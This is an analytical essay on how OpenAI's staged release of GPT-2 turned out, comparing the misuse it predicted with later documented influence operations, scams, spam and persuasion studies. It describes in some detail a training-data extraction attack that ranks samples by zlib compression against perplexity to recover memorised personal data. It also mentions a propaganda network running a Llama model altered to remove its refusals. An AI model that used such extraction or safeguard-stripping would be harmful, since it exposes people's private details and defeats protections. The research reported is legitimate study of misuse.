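Security researchers tried something closer to real propaganda by fine-tuning GPT-2 on posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency, as Google Cloud's *Attention is All They Need* describes. The posts came from public collections, one of which held almost 3 million tweets. A propagandist could have downloaded the same files, but the experiment doesn't show that any did.

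Propagandists may have seen little reason to use GPT-2. Micah Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) mentions sceptics who doubted the benefit for much the same reasons as the critics of 2019, namely that people would have to check the output and that false content costs little to produce.

### Bots that admitted to being bots

People used GPT-2 to write social media posts. Fagni, Falchi and colleagues (2020), in *TweepFake*, collected tweets from 23 bots that imitated 17 real people's accounts. Ten of the bots used GPT-2 and supplied 3,711 of the tweets. OpenAI had listed impersonation among the misuses it feared, so these bots might look like what it predicted.

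However, the researchers had found the bots by searching for accounts that mentioned text-generation technology in their profiles or on related code pages, and most such bots were not meant to fool anyone. Fagni and colleagues wrote that there was "still no misuse episode" involving machine-written posts on social media, but their method could not have found one, because someone using a bot to deceive people would not have advertised what it was. The collection shows that hobbyists could easily put GPT-2 on Twitter, but not how many people did so secretly.

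### Nonsense in scientific journals

The most suspicious text appeared in academic publishing. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) reported that some published papers replaced standard technical terms with bizarre synonyms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence and "irregular timberland" for random forest, a common machine-learning method. Many of these papers appeared in one journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, which had begun accepting papers much faster than before.

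The researchers used the detector that OpenAI had released with the full model to score the journal's abstracts and several comparison groups. Each score ranges from 0 to 1 and is meant as the probability that a machine wrote the text.

| Abstracts | Number | Share scoring 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Recent papers that the journal accepted within 30 days | 389 | 81% |
| Earlier papers in the same journal, handled more slowly | 50 | 16% |
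| Papers on similar topics in well-regarded mathematics journals | 50 | 0% |
| The same mathematics papers, machine-translated into Chinese and back | 50 | 20% |
| Chinese papers, machine-translated into English | 50 | 36% |
| A large sample of the publisher's papers from 2021 | 139,236 | 3% |

Cabanac and colleagues estimated that the journal had accepted around 500 questionable papers, and the publisher issued formal expressions of concern about six special issues. But the scores are not evidence that anyone used GPT-2. Machine translation alone raised the share of high scores among the mathematics papers from 0% to 20%. In one of the suspect papers, the researchers found a garbled copy of a web article about a water leak detector. The original scored 0.04 and the garbled copy 0.88, so human-written text could score highly after rewriting.

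The odd phrases seem to have come from Spinbot, a website that had offered free rewriting for about a decade. It replaces words with synonyms, and the researchers reproduced the tortured phrases by entering the correct terms. GPT-2 would be an unlikely source for "counterfeit consciousness", since it was trained to choose probable words and "artificial intelligence" is far more common. The papers are therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 was misused, although they are strong evidence of misconduct.

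OpenAI's detector nonetheless helped expose them. Cabanac's follow-up, *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022), reports that he and his collaborators had flagged 2,225 problematic papers by October 2021, though they found most of these by searching directly for the phrases.

### Ordinary uses

Most of the documented uses of GPT-2 were harmless, and many began before the full release. Solaiman and colleagues listed several in 2019:

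- Deep TabNine, which suggests how to finish a line of computer code and was trained on about two million files from the code-sharing site GitHub
- a system for correcting grammar, from the writing-software company Grammarly
- the Write with Transformer website, from the AI company Hugging Face
- poetry generators, chatbots and games
- an experimental system for answering medical questions

The best-known game was AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which players type what they want to do and the model writes what happens next. GPT-2 tended to drift off topic, but this was less of a problem in a game, where players may enjoy a surprising turn, than in propaganda, which has to stay on message.

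People could start building most of these products with the smaller models, so the staged release only delayed better versions.

### Personal data in the weights

Researchers also used the published weights to study language models, and found a danger that OpenAI had not listed in 2019. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-2 could repeat passages from its training text word for word, including people's names, addresses and telephone numbers.

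Many specialists had thought GPT-2 was unlikely to have memorised its training text, because a model that has done so should predict that text much better than text it has never seen, and GPT-2 was only about 10% better. But this figure is an average over the whole dataset, and the model could still have memorised a small number of passages. Carlini and colleagues called a passage "*k*-eidetic memorized" if they could get the model to produce it and it appeared in no more than *k* training documents. The number of documents matters because repeating a telephone number found on a single page is more worrying than repeating a software licence found on thousands.

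To find such passages, they had GPT-2 generate 200,000 samples by each of three methods. They then needed to pick out the memorised ones. GPT-2 finds memorised text very predictable, so its perplexity on that text is low, but it also finds "I love you. I love you." predictable. One of their solutions was to compare GPT-2 with zlib, an ordinary program for compressing files. Repetitive text compresses to almost nothing, but a telephone number does not. They could therefore rank the samples by

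size after compression by zlib / logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity

A high value means that the passage is complicated but GPT-2 predicts it easily, probably because the passage was in its training data. The researchers tried six ranking methods and checked 1,800 highly ranked samples by searching the web and asking OpenAI to compare them with the training data. They confirmed 604 memorised passages. Of these, 46 named individuals outside news stories and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private people. In one case, GPT-2 produced a person's full name, address, email address, telephone number and fax number.

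The actual harm was small, because all this text was already on the public web. Carlini and colleagues had chosen GPT-2 partly for that reason. They argued that repeating public information in a different context can still violate privacy. A person who gives a telephone number as the contact for a software project has not agreed to let a chatbot give it to strangers. Larger models also memorised more, and companies were starting to train models on private messages.

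OpenAI's 2019 list consisted of things that malicious people might write with the model. But a model can leak personal data even when nobody intends harm, for example by producing a memorised address in reply to an innocent question. This supports critics such as Zhang, who expected outsiders to learn more from using the model than from reading about it. It also gives some support to caution, because OpenAI could not delete anyone's telephone number from copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

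Keeping the weights secret would not have removed the danger, because the attack requires only querying a model and seeing the probabilities it assigns to words. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) later reported that ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI has never published, also produced memorised training text. Researchers still use GPT-2's open weights for this work. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) used the full GPT-2 as its main model for studying how language models memorise email addresses.

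### How much silence proves

The lack of a known influence operation is evidence that none took place, but how good this evidence is depends on how likely people were to notice one. Let *d* be the probability that somebody would have detected and reported a given kind of misuse if it had happened. If it did not happen, silence is certain (ignoring false reports). If it did happen, the probability of silence is 1 − *d*. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence,

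odds of misuse after silence = odds of misuse before × (1 − d)

To detect misuse, somebody has to notice the activity and find out that GPT-2 wrote the text. The probability of detection, *d*, is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of the second, given the first. The table uses illustrative probabilities to show what an absence of reported misuse would imply for someone who initially gave misuse a 50% chance.

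| Kind of misuse | Noticed | Traced to GPT-2 | d | Chance of misuse after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of spam with obvious GPT-2 errors | 99% | 90% | 0.89 | 10% |
| Flood of spam that reads like any other | 99% | 30% | 0.30 | 41% |
| Small operation by a state | 10% | 30% | 0.03 | 49% |

The absence of reports is strong evidence against the first kind of misuse but almost no evidence against the last. A state operation is harder to notice partly because it can be small. If each message independently has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the operation, the probability that at least one of *m* messages exposes it is 1 − 0.999ᵐ, which is about 18% for 200 messages and over 99% for 5,000.

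Several of the cases above suggest that *d* was low even for fairly conspicuous activity. Weiss supplied more than half the comments in a federal consultation, but readers could not pick them out. The website blocked his laptop but accepted the remaining comments from elsewhere. Cabanac and colleagues noticed hundreds of suspicious papers but could not tell which program had produced the text.

Investigators' past successes are also a poor guide to whether GPT-2 was misused. Goldstein and colleagues noted that Meta and Twitter had removed well over a hundred influence operations since 2016, but that investigators often discover such operations because they repeat the same text. An operation could have avoided this repetition by using GPT-2. Detection software might not have helped either, since two detectors failed to recognise the tweets of a later bot network that probably used ChatGPT,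 according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Identify False Twitter Personas Likely Powered by ChatGPT*.

The lack of reported cases shouldn't much change estimates of whether state operations used GPT-2. Those estimates depend on whether a government that could already hire thousands of writers would have wanted the model. The lack of reports is better evidence that GPT-2 did little harm than that it went unused, because an operation small enough to escape notice will usually have reached few people. Phishing is an exception, since one convincing email to the right official can do serious damage.

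OpenAI had worried most about abuse "at scale", which is the kind people are most likely to notice. Its failure to find any in 2019 is fairly good evidence that nobody was flooding the forums it watched with text from the smaller versions. It is weaker evidence about spam elsewhere on the web, where readers had little reason to ask what had written it.

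## Whether the predicted misuse came with later models

From June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters, through an API instead of publishing its weights. Customers used the model through OpenAI's servers, where the company could monitor them and cut them off, so it saw much more of what people did with GPT-3 than it had with GPT-2.

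### What people did with GPT-3

In March 2022, after nearly two years of API access, Brundage and seven colleagues reported in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". They had prepared mainly for influence operations, but OpenAI had since stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. They gave two examples, spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

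OpenAI had listed spam as a possible misuse in February 2019 but underestimated how common it would be compared with propaganda. The company also worried at first about long text, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so it limited how much GPT-3 could write at a time. A pilot study found that such limits had little effect on how often customers broke the rules, and the staff came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk. Zelikman had said much the same about GPT-2 in 2019.

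OpenAI gave no figures for any kind of misuse, so its review can't show how rare propaganda was. Customers had to join a waiting list until shortly before the review, and OpenAI examined what they planned to build, so propagandists had good reason to avoid the service.

### Misleading news articles

The clearest case of machine-written fake news is CopyCop, a Russian network of websites that pose as local newspapers and broadcasters. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*, the network used AI to plagiarise, translate and slant articles from real news organisations, and published more than 19,000 a month in 2024. A writer rewriting ten articles every working day would finish about 210 a month, so it would have taken about 90 people to produce as many.

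CopyCop is also the closest match to what OpenAI feared in 2019, because its operators probably run a model on their own machines. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) identifies the likely operator as John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from Russian military intelligence. Meta had published the weights of Llama 3, and the model was probably a version of it altered to no longer refuse requests.

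The evidence for this is fairly good. Dougan told a meeting in Moscow about an "uncensored" Llama model, and during a television interview his screen showed software for running models locally. The US Treasury says Russian military intelligence paid for his servers. Recorded Future is less certain which version he used, because it inferred the version partly from a stray date in an article the model produced.

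The likely model has 8 billion parameters, only about five times as many as GPT-2. But Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, whereas GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text come to roughly 10 billion. Llama 3 can also follow an instruction to rewrite an article, which GPT-2 could not do reliably. A propagandist in 2019 could have run GPT-2 privately, as Dougan seems to run Llama, but GPT-2 would have been much less useful.

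Even with Llama, CopyCop published some articles that still contained text meant for the model's user, including requests for clearer instructions. Recorded Future thinks that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and that this probably hampers CopyCop when it uses local models.

Few people seem to have read the machine-written articles. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* reports "little to no amplification" of CopyCop's new AI content on social media by early June 2024. In 2025, the network created at least 300 websites by September. But of 35 aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own invented stories or appeared on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news.

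The stories that did spread were mostly forged documents, fake interviews and deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio), which pro-Russian influencers promoted. Recorded Future rates their reach on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, devised the scale for Brookings. It runs from category one, for an operation that stays on one platform and does not spread, to category six, for one that provokes a policy response or a call for violence. CopyCop's stories regularly reached categories three and four, which means they spread to several platforms or the mainstream media, and had previously reached category five.

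CopyCop's machine-written articles mainly helped by making its websites look real. TechTalks had argued in 2019 that easily produced text was of little use without a site that readers trusted, and had counted the effort of building such a site separately from writing. CopyCop's operators reduced that effort by using machine-written text to build their sites.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined how AI affected the output of DC Weekly, a site linked to the same network. After the site adopted AI in 2023, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. Participants in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones, but the study did not measure whether the site's real readers changed their minds.

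Other operations tried to get articles into real publications. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes an Iranian group that invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The group used ChatGPT to create the journalists and write copy. A researcher quoted in Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026) said the copy seemed authentic enough for real outlets to publish. Publication let the group reach the outlets' existing readers.

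Yet some propagandists still prefer copying text to generating it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed the "International Burke Institute", a supposed research organisation that ranked countries by sovereignty in a way that favoured Russia. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 of the articles attributed to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly for social media posts advertising the site. They apparently found it easier to steal long articles, which only had to look scholarly, than to generate them.

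### Impersonating other people

Scammers have used language models to help them pose as real people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group, probably based in Cambodia, that impersonated lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The group offered to recover money people had lost to earlier frauds and asked for fees in advance. It used ChatGPT to write like an American lawyer and to make fake bar association membership cards.

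The scammers most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their victims. OpenAI's 2019 list did not mention translation, and GPT-2 was poor at it. A criminal who already has a plausible story but does not know the victim's language may find translation more useful than text generation.

The scammers' messages suggested that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms also issued public warnings about the fraud. Nobody has shown how much less the group would have stolen using human translators.

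State-backed groups have stolen identities too. The Burke Institute put an Australian food science professor's name and photograph on an article about migration. OpenAI also found reports in which a user linked to Chinese law enforcement described forging documents and impersonating US officials to intimidate critics. There is no evidence in either case that a language model imitated a particular person's writing style, which is what GPT-2 would have contributed to impersonation.

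### Abusive and faked social media posts

Propagandists began using language models for social media posts soon after good chatbots became widely available. OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, described five. Between them, they used OpenAI's tools to write comments in several languages, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, make images and fix code (Michigan Public, 2024). None of the five scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

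Later operations scored from one to four. The table gives OpenAI's assessments, including those in its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

| Reported | Operation | Visible audience | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | No significant audience | 2 or lower |
| February 2026 | Network aimed at Argentina | Facebook pages with a few hundred followers; articles in regional outlets | Low 4 |
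| February 2026 | Posts and articles on African politics, probably from Russia | One Facebook page with about 3,000 followers; articles on news sites | Low 4 |
| February 2026 | Comments linked to Rybar, a Russian network | Between 57 and over 150,000 views for posts from one batch | High 3 |
| June 2026 | Two Chinese campaigns about US technology policy | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Few views for most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |

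The scores describe where the material spread, not how many people read it. The Argentine network scored 4 because local news sites published some of its articles, although its typical Facebook post received fewer than ten reactions. The table covers only people OpenAI caught using its own products.

The Rybar case comes close to an experiment on what makes a post succeed. A user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most viewed had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Views differed by a factor of about 2,600, but views per follower differed by a factor of only about 3.6. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI, which is what the critics of 2019 would have predicted.

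Language models have not removed the need for staff either. The same Chinese user's reports described a campaign against dissidents and foreign politicians with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The campaign ran Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own computers. ChatGPT refused the user's request to help plan an attack on the reputation of Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help, and one of its hashtags spread on a small scale.

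However, automation may be reducing the work that influence operations require. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a review of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. The news station WDBO reports that the review includes nine cases of groups that created hundreds of accounts resembling those of ordinary people and used them to promote the same political view over a week. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* adds that none of the influence cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, so such operations do not require the best available AI.

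Abusive posts can do harm without a large audience, so the evidence that fake posts seldom find one is a poor guide to how much harm abusive posts do. A hundred threatening messages read only by their target can frighten that person into silence and still score only one on the Breakout Scale. Chinese operators have repeatedly sought insults to direct at Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", and in one case OpenAI's models refused to write them.

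### Spam and phishing

Criminals have adopted language models most widely for spam. The email security company Barracuda, working with university researchers, estimated in *Half the Spam in Your Inbox Is Generated by AI* (2025) that models had written 51% of the spam it detected in April 2025. The researchers assumed that people had written nearly all email before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and used those older messages to check how often their detector was wrong. The AI-written share of spam rose after the launch, so spammers did not need GPT-4 or a later model to start.

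The estimate covers messages that Barracuda had already identified as spam, and so had mostly stopped. It shows that spammers changed how they write, but not that more spam reached people or that more people fell for it. The share was much lower, at 14%, among emails in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or business partner to get money. These emails take little time to write, and their success depends on choosing the right victim and moment.

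In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 participants and counted who clicked on a link. Generic messages got 12% of recipients to click. Personalised messages got 54% to click, whether a human expert or an automated AI system had prepared them, and 56% when a person assisted the AI. Although the AI only matched the experts, the labour it saves could still do serious damage, because criminals who once found it worth the effort to personalise messages only for rich victims can now do so for everyone.

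State hackers have made the same change. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that language models had become "essential tools" for government-backed groups, partly for writing phishing messages quickly. It had not yet seen hackers or propagandists gain "breakthrough capabilities" from AI. Three months later, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift to "industrial-scale application" of such models. The two assessments are compatible because a familiar attack can become much more common without becoming more advanced.

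Other scammers have used language models for part of the conversation. A second Cambodian group ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men, using an AI chatbot as the receptionist and human staff to collect the money. OpenAI thought the group was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, though this estimate rested mainly on what the scammers had typed. The group found its victims through paid advertisements on social media, which OpenAI considered a key reason for its success.

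### Whether machine-written text changes minds

In the Kreps experiments of 2019, GPT-2's stories did little to change people's political views. Later models were more persuasive, partly because researchers gave them easier topics and more effective ways of arguing.

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3 in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3 write new articles making the same points. More than 8,000 Americans took part. Among those who had not read an article on a subject, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's articles therefore raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, or 83% of the original's 23-point effect. A person could close the gap by improving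 the prompts or discarding weak articles.

This is a large effect, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 was far more persuasive than GPT-2. Kreps and McCain had asked about immigration, a familiar subject, while Goldstein's participants read about claims that many had probably never considered. Goldstein's team also asked for opinions immediately after the reading, so some of the change may have faded within days.

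Chatbots can also respond to a person's objections. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Conversation was substantially more persuasive than a single written message. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The most effective approach was to make many factual claims, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

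The result most relevant to the 2019 debate was that this training made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2024. Someone who wanted a persuasive chatbot might therefore not need a company's permission.

*Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied actual elections. About 2,300 Americans discussed the 2024 presidential race with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. A chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one favouring Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by around 10 points. The effects in the American experiment were several times larger than those usually measured for political advertisements.

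But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, and few voters do so unprompted. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a survey in which 8% of US adults reported using a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Even if someone had secretly controlled every one of those chatbots and moved every user by 3.9 points, the average American adult would have moved by

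0.08 × 3.9 ≈ 0.3 points

Most people asked for facts such as the election date, so the real figure would be lower. It would rise if people came to rely on chatbots for political advice.

### The elections of 2024 and 2026

According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), many experts expected 2024 to be the "first AI election". The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined that year's known election deepfakes in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). They found no intention to deceive in half of them, as when a campaign used AI to translate a candidate's speech. They judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta likewise reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms around that year's major elections.

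Both findings are better evidence about fake images, audio and video than about text. Fact-checkers can often tell that a picture is synthetic, but they can't reliably tell whether a model wrote a false sentence. Meta's figure would therefore leave out much of what OpenAI had warned about.

AI was far more visible in the US midterm elections of 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated advertisements by October. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, values them at over $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. This spending shows how widely campaigns adopted AI, but not how many voters it misled. It also came largely from the candidates' own side, whereas OpenAI had described people hiding behind fake accounts.

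Foreign groups were active as well. On 20 October a video, probably generated with AI, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account. Researchers attributed the video to Storm-1516, which Recorded Future treats as another name for CopyCop. By the next morning Google's and Microsoft's chatbots were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it.

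OpenAI did not foresee in 2019 that language models would spread propaganda as well as write it. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) describes a test in which chatbots cited one propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries. The chatbots' owners did not intend to deceive anyone, but Russian groups have deliberately used language models to spread propaganda in other cases.

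Nobody has shown that any of this changed an election result. Drozdiak points out that the effect on the midterms is hard to determine, partly because foreign campaigns may aim to weaken support for Ukraine in general rather than to defeat a particular candidate.

### Demand, distribution and effects that nobody can measure

One explanation for these modest results, which the sceptics Simon, Altay and Mercier gave in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), is that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. Most people see little of it and get their news from mainstream sources, while a small group seeks it out and already has more than it can read. A model that triples the supply gives that group more choice but does not make other people want it. Better writing adds little, because falsehoods already convince people inclined to believe them.

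This extends the 2019 bottleneck argument from the costs of running an operation to the habits of its audience, and the evidence since then mostly supports it. CopyCop published thousands of articles a month, but hardly anyone shared them. Whether the same batch of tweets succeeded depended largely on who posted them.

The sceptics' argument is weaker where good text gets a propagandist past a gatekeeper, such as an editor. Editors had placed the Iranian group's articles in publications that readers already used, so readers did not have to seek them out. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate wants an accurate answer, and can be misled without any demand for falsehood. The argument also has little bearing on phishing, because the victims never wanted the message.

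A second reply is that the effects may be real but too diffuse to detect. Suppose AI propaganda moved 0.1% of voters, enough to decide a very close election. The 95% margin of error of a simple random poll on an evenly divided question is about

0.98 / √n

where *n* is the number of respondents. To reduce it to 0.1 percentage points, a pollster would need about 960,000 people. An ordinary poll of 1,000 has a margin of 3.1 points, so it could miss an effect thirty times as large. The same calculation limits what those who fear such effects can claim, since they can't detect them either.

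Some effects may also take years to appear. Dougan has said he wants to influence what chatbots learn, and a false story planted now might turn up in a later model's answers. People might also stop trusting genuine news because they know how easily anyone can fake a story, and a study of a single campaign would not detect that loss of trust.

Investigators may also be missing operations. OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their own customers but not people who run open-weight models, and investigators detected CopyCop partly because of its careless editing. The US government has also closed the FBI and intelligence units that tracked foreign influence, according to Drozdiak. Still, as with GPT-2, any operations that investigators have missed are probably small.

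### How the four predictions turned out

All four kinds of misuse happened, as Clark said in 2024, but they differed in timing and effect.

| Prediction | Common by | Models involved | Measured effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | 2023–24 | Commercial models; later Llama 3 on private servers | Many more articles, few of them widely shared; some published by real outlets | Late, with less effect than feared |
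| Impersonation | 2025–26 | ChatGPT, mainly for translation | Victims reported, but no verified total | Late; effect unknown |
| Abusive or faked posts | 2024 | ChatGPT, Claude and Chinese open-weight models | Usually small audiences; harm to harassed individuals unmeasured | Late; fake posts had less effect than feared, abuse unknown |
| Spam and phishing | 2023–25 | Models from ChatGPT onwards | About half of detected spam; phishing as effective as an expert's in one test | Late, but widely adopted; extra losses unknown |

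The dates are approximate because they depend on when investigators looked as well as when misuse began. Even the earliest is more than three years after OpenAI released the full GPT-2, later than the "one or two years" Clark had given MIT Technology Review. The delay was shortest for spam, which doesn't need a reputable sender and loses the sender almost nothing if most copies fail. OpenAI had put spam last on its list and spent its first two years with GPT-3 preparing mainly for propaganda.

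## Whether withholding the model achieved anything

OpenAI kept the weights of the full GPT-2 private for almost nine months. The misuse it feared became common only years later and with other models, so the delay can't have prevented much of it. The delay might still have been useful if it kept the model's abilities away from would-be abusers for a while, or if other people used the time to prepare. OpenAI could not decide alone how long the delay would last, because anyone who trained an equivalent model could publish it.

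### How long the full model stayed out of reach

In August 2019 OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups, which it did not name, that had replicated GPT-2 by training an equivalent model themselves. It said these conversations were difficult because they concerned proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to approach. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how far other replications had got. Before the announcement, OpenAI had not known whether or how soon other laboratories would publish similar systems, so it could not tell how much time it would gain by delaying the release.

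Some of those groups may have overestimated their success, as Connor Leahy did. Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had replicated the full model and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. The most expensive part was about a week on a large cluster of TPU processors, which Google provided through a research programme that required no formal qualifications from him.

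Leahy then talked for an hour with Clark, Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI, but still meant to publish. According to *the hacker learns to trust* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes his account, Buck Shlegeris of MIRI persuaded him to keep the model private. Shlegeris argued that somebody would one day create something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers needed to be used to respecting one another's safety concerns.

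Leahy's decision not to release his copy of GPT-2 made little practical difference, because the copy was poor. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) gives its perplexity on LAMBADA as 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2 and 99 for the previous record (lower is better). Leahy thought his model less dangerous than the small version that anyone could already download, although somebody might have saved computing power by starting from his. He had used a more powerful machine than OpenAI's, but had to guess at training settings that OpenAI's paper left out. The missing training code may have been a bigger obstacle for him than the missing weights, though critics said much less about it.

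Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, got round this obstacle by adapting the code for Grover. Shortly after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version in August, they published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reported perplexities similar to the original's on most datasets. Google had again donated the computing, which they valued at about $50,000, the same as Howard's estimate in February.

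The students argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, and that a great many others could copy it, since two people with no experience in language modelling had done so. Like Grover's developers, they believed that defenders needed such a model to detect its text. They had tried several times to ask OpenAI's researchers about technical details, without success.

The students replicated GPT-2 with access to Google's programme, which doesn't show that a spammer could have done the same, because a spammer would have had to pay the $50,000 or mislead Google. Once the students had published their weights, however, spammers no longer needed to train a model.

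Larger companies had no difficulty building similar models. By August Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2, while developing ways to split a network across many processors. In September Salesforce published CTRL, which had about 1.6 billion parameters. Socher, who had not been worried about GPT-2's release, helped create it. Users could steer CTRL with "control codes" for the kind of text they wanted, such as a news story or a review. This partly solved the problem of GPT-2's text drifting off topic.

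The public therefore had no model of this size for about six months, from February to late August. For the last two and a half months of the staged release, OpenAI was withholding a model when people could get one of the same size elsewhere. Well-funded groups probably didn't need to wait six months. Solaiman and colleagues expected the staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills and resources.

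### What the delay produced

OpenAI could point to several results from the nine months. It could have obtained most of them without withholding the weights.

| Result | Did OpenAI have to withhold the weights? |
|---|---|
| Partners' studies of readers, extremist use, detection and bias | No, but after a full release the findings could not have changed the decision |
| Dataset of text from all four versions | No, since anyone with the weights can generate such text |
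| Detector for synthetic text | No, since developers can train one on samples |
| Agreement for sharing models with researchers | Yes, since nobody needs permission to study a public model |
| Similar restraint by other developers | Yes, since OpenAI had to set the example |

The partners' studies would have been most valuable if one of them had found a reason to stop the release. None did, so OpenAI never needed to change course.

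Some of the research might have gone faster with public weights. To look for bias, Solaiman and colleagues collected at least 100 outputs for each of several prompts and sorted them by hand. They found, for example, that GPT-2 usually made "the criminal" a man and tended to associate "God" with Christianity. They wrote that nobody had a standard method for such work and that GPT-2's biases were not obvious before analysis, which are both reasons to let many researchers study the model.

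The sharing agreement did depend on secrecy, and OpenAI published a generic version of the agreement for other laboratories to use. Partners could use the model only for approved research and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks. They also had to submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partners'.

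These terms gave a few researchers early access, but the researchers were an imperfect check on OpenAI because it decided who could study the model and could stop them from publishing. The arrangement was also hard to extend to more people, because each agreement took extensive negotiation and each additional partner increased the risk of a leak. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms.

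Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's RoBERTa-based detector is partial evidence against this, since its developers needed only samples of GPT-2's text. However, OpenAI could generate any samples it wanted from the full model, while outsiders had only the samples it had published.

Cohen and Gokaslan also contributed indirectly to that detector. To train their copy of GPT-2, they had rebuilt OpenAI's unpublished dataset as OpenWebText. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), Facebook used OpenWebText to develop RoBERTa. The dataset had about 1.2 million downloads from Hugging Face in February 2023, more than any other dataset there. Gokaslan thought it had become a standard because OpenAI never released the original.

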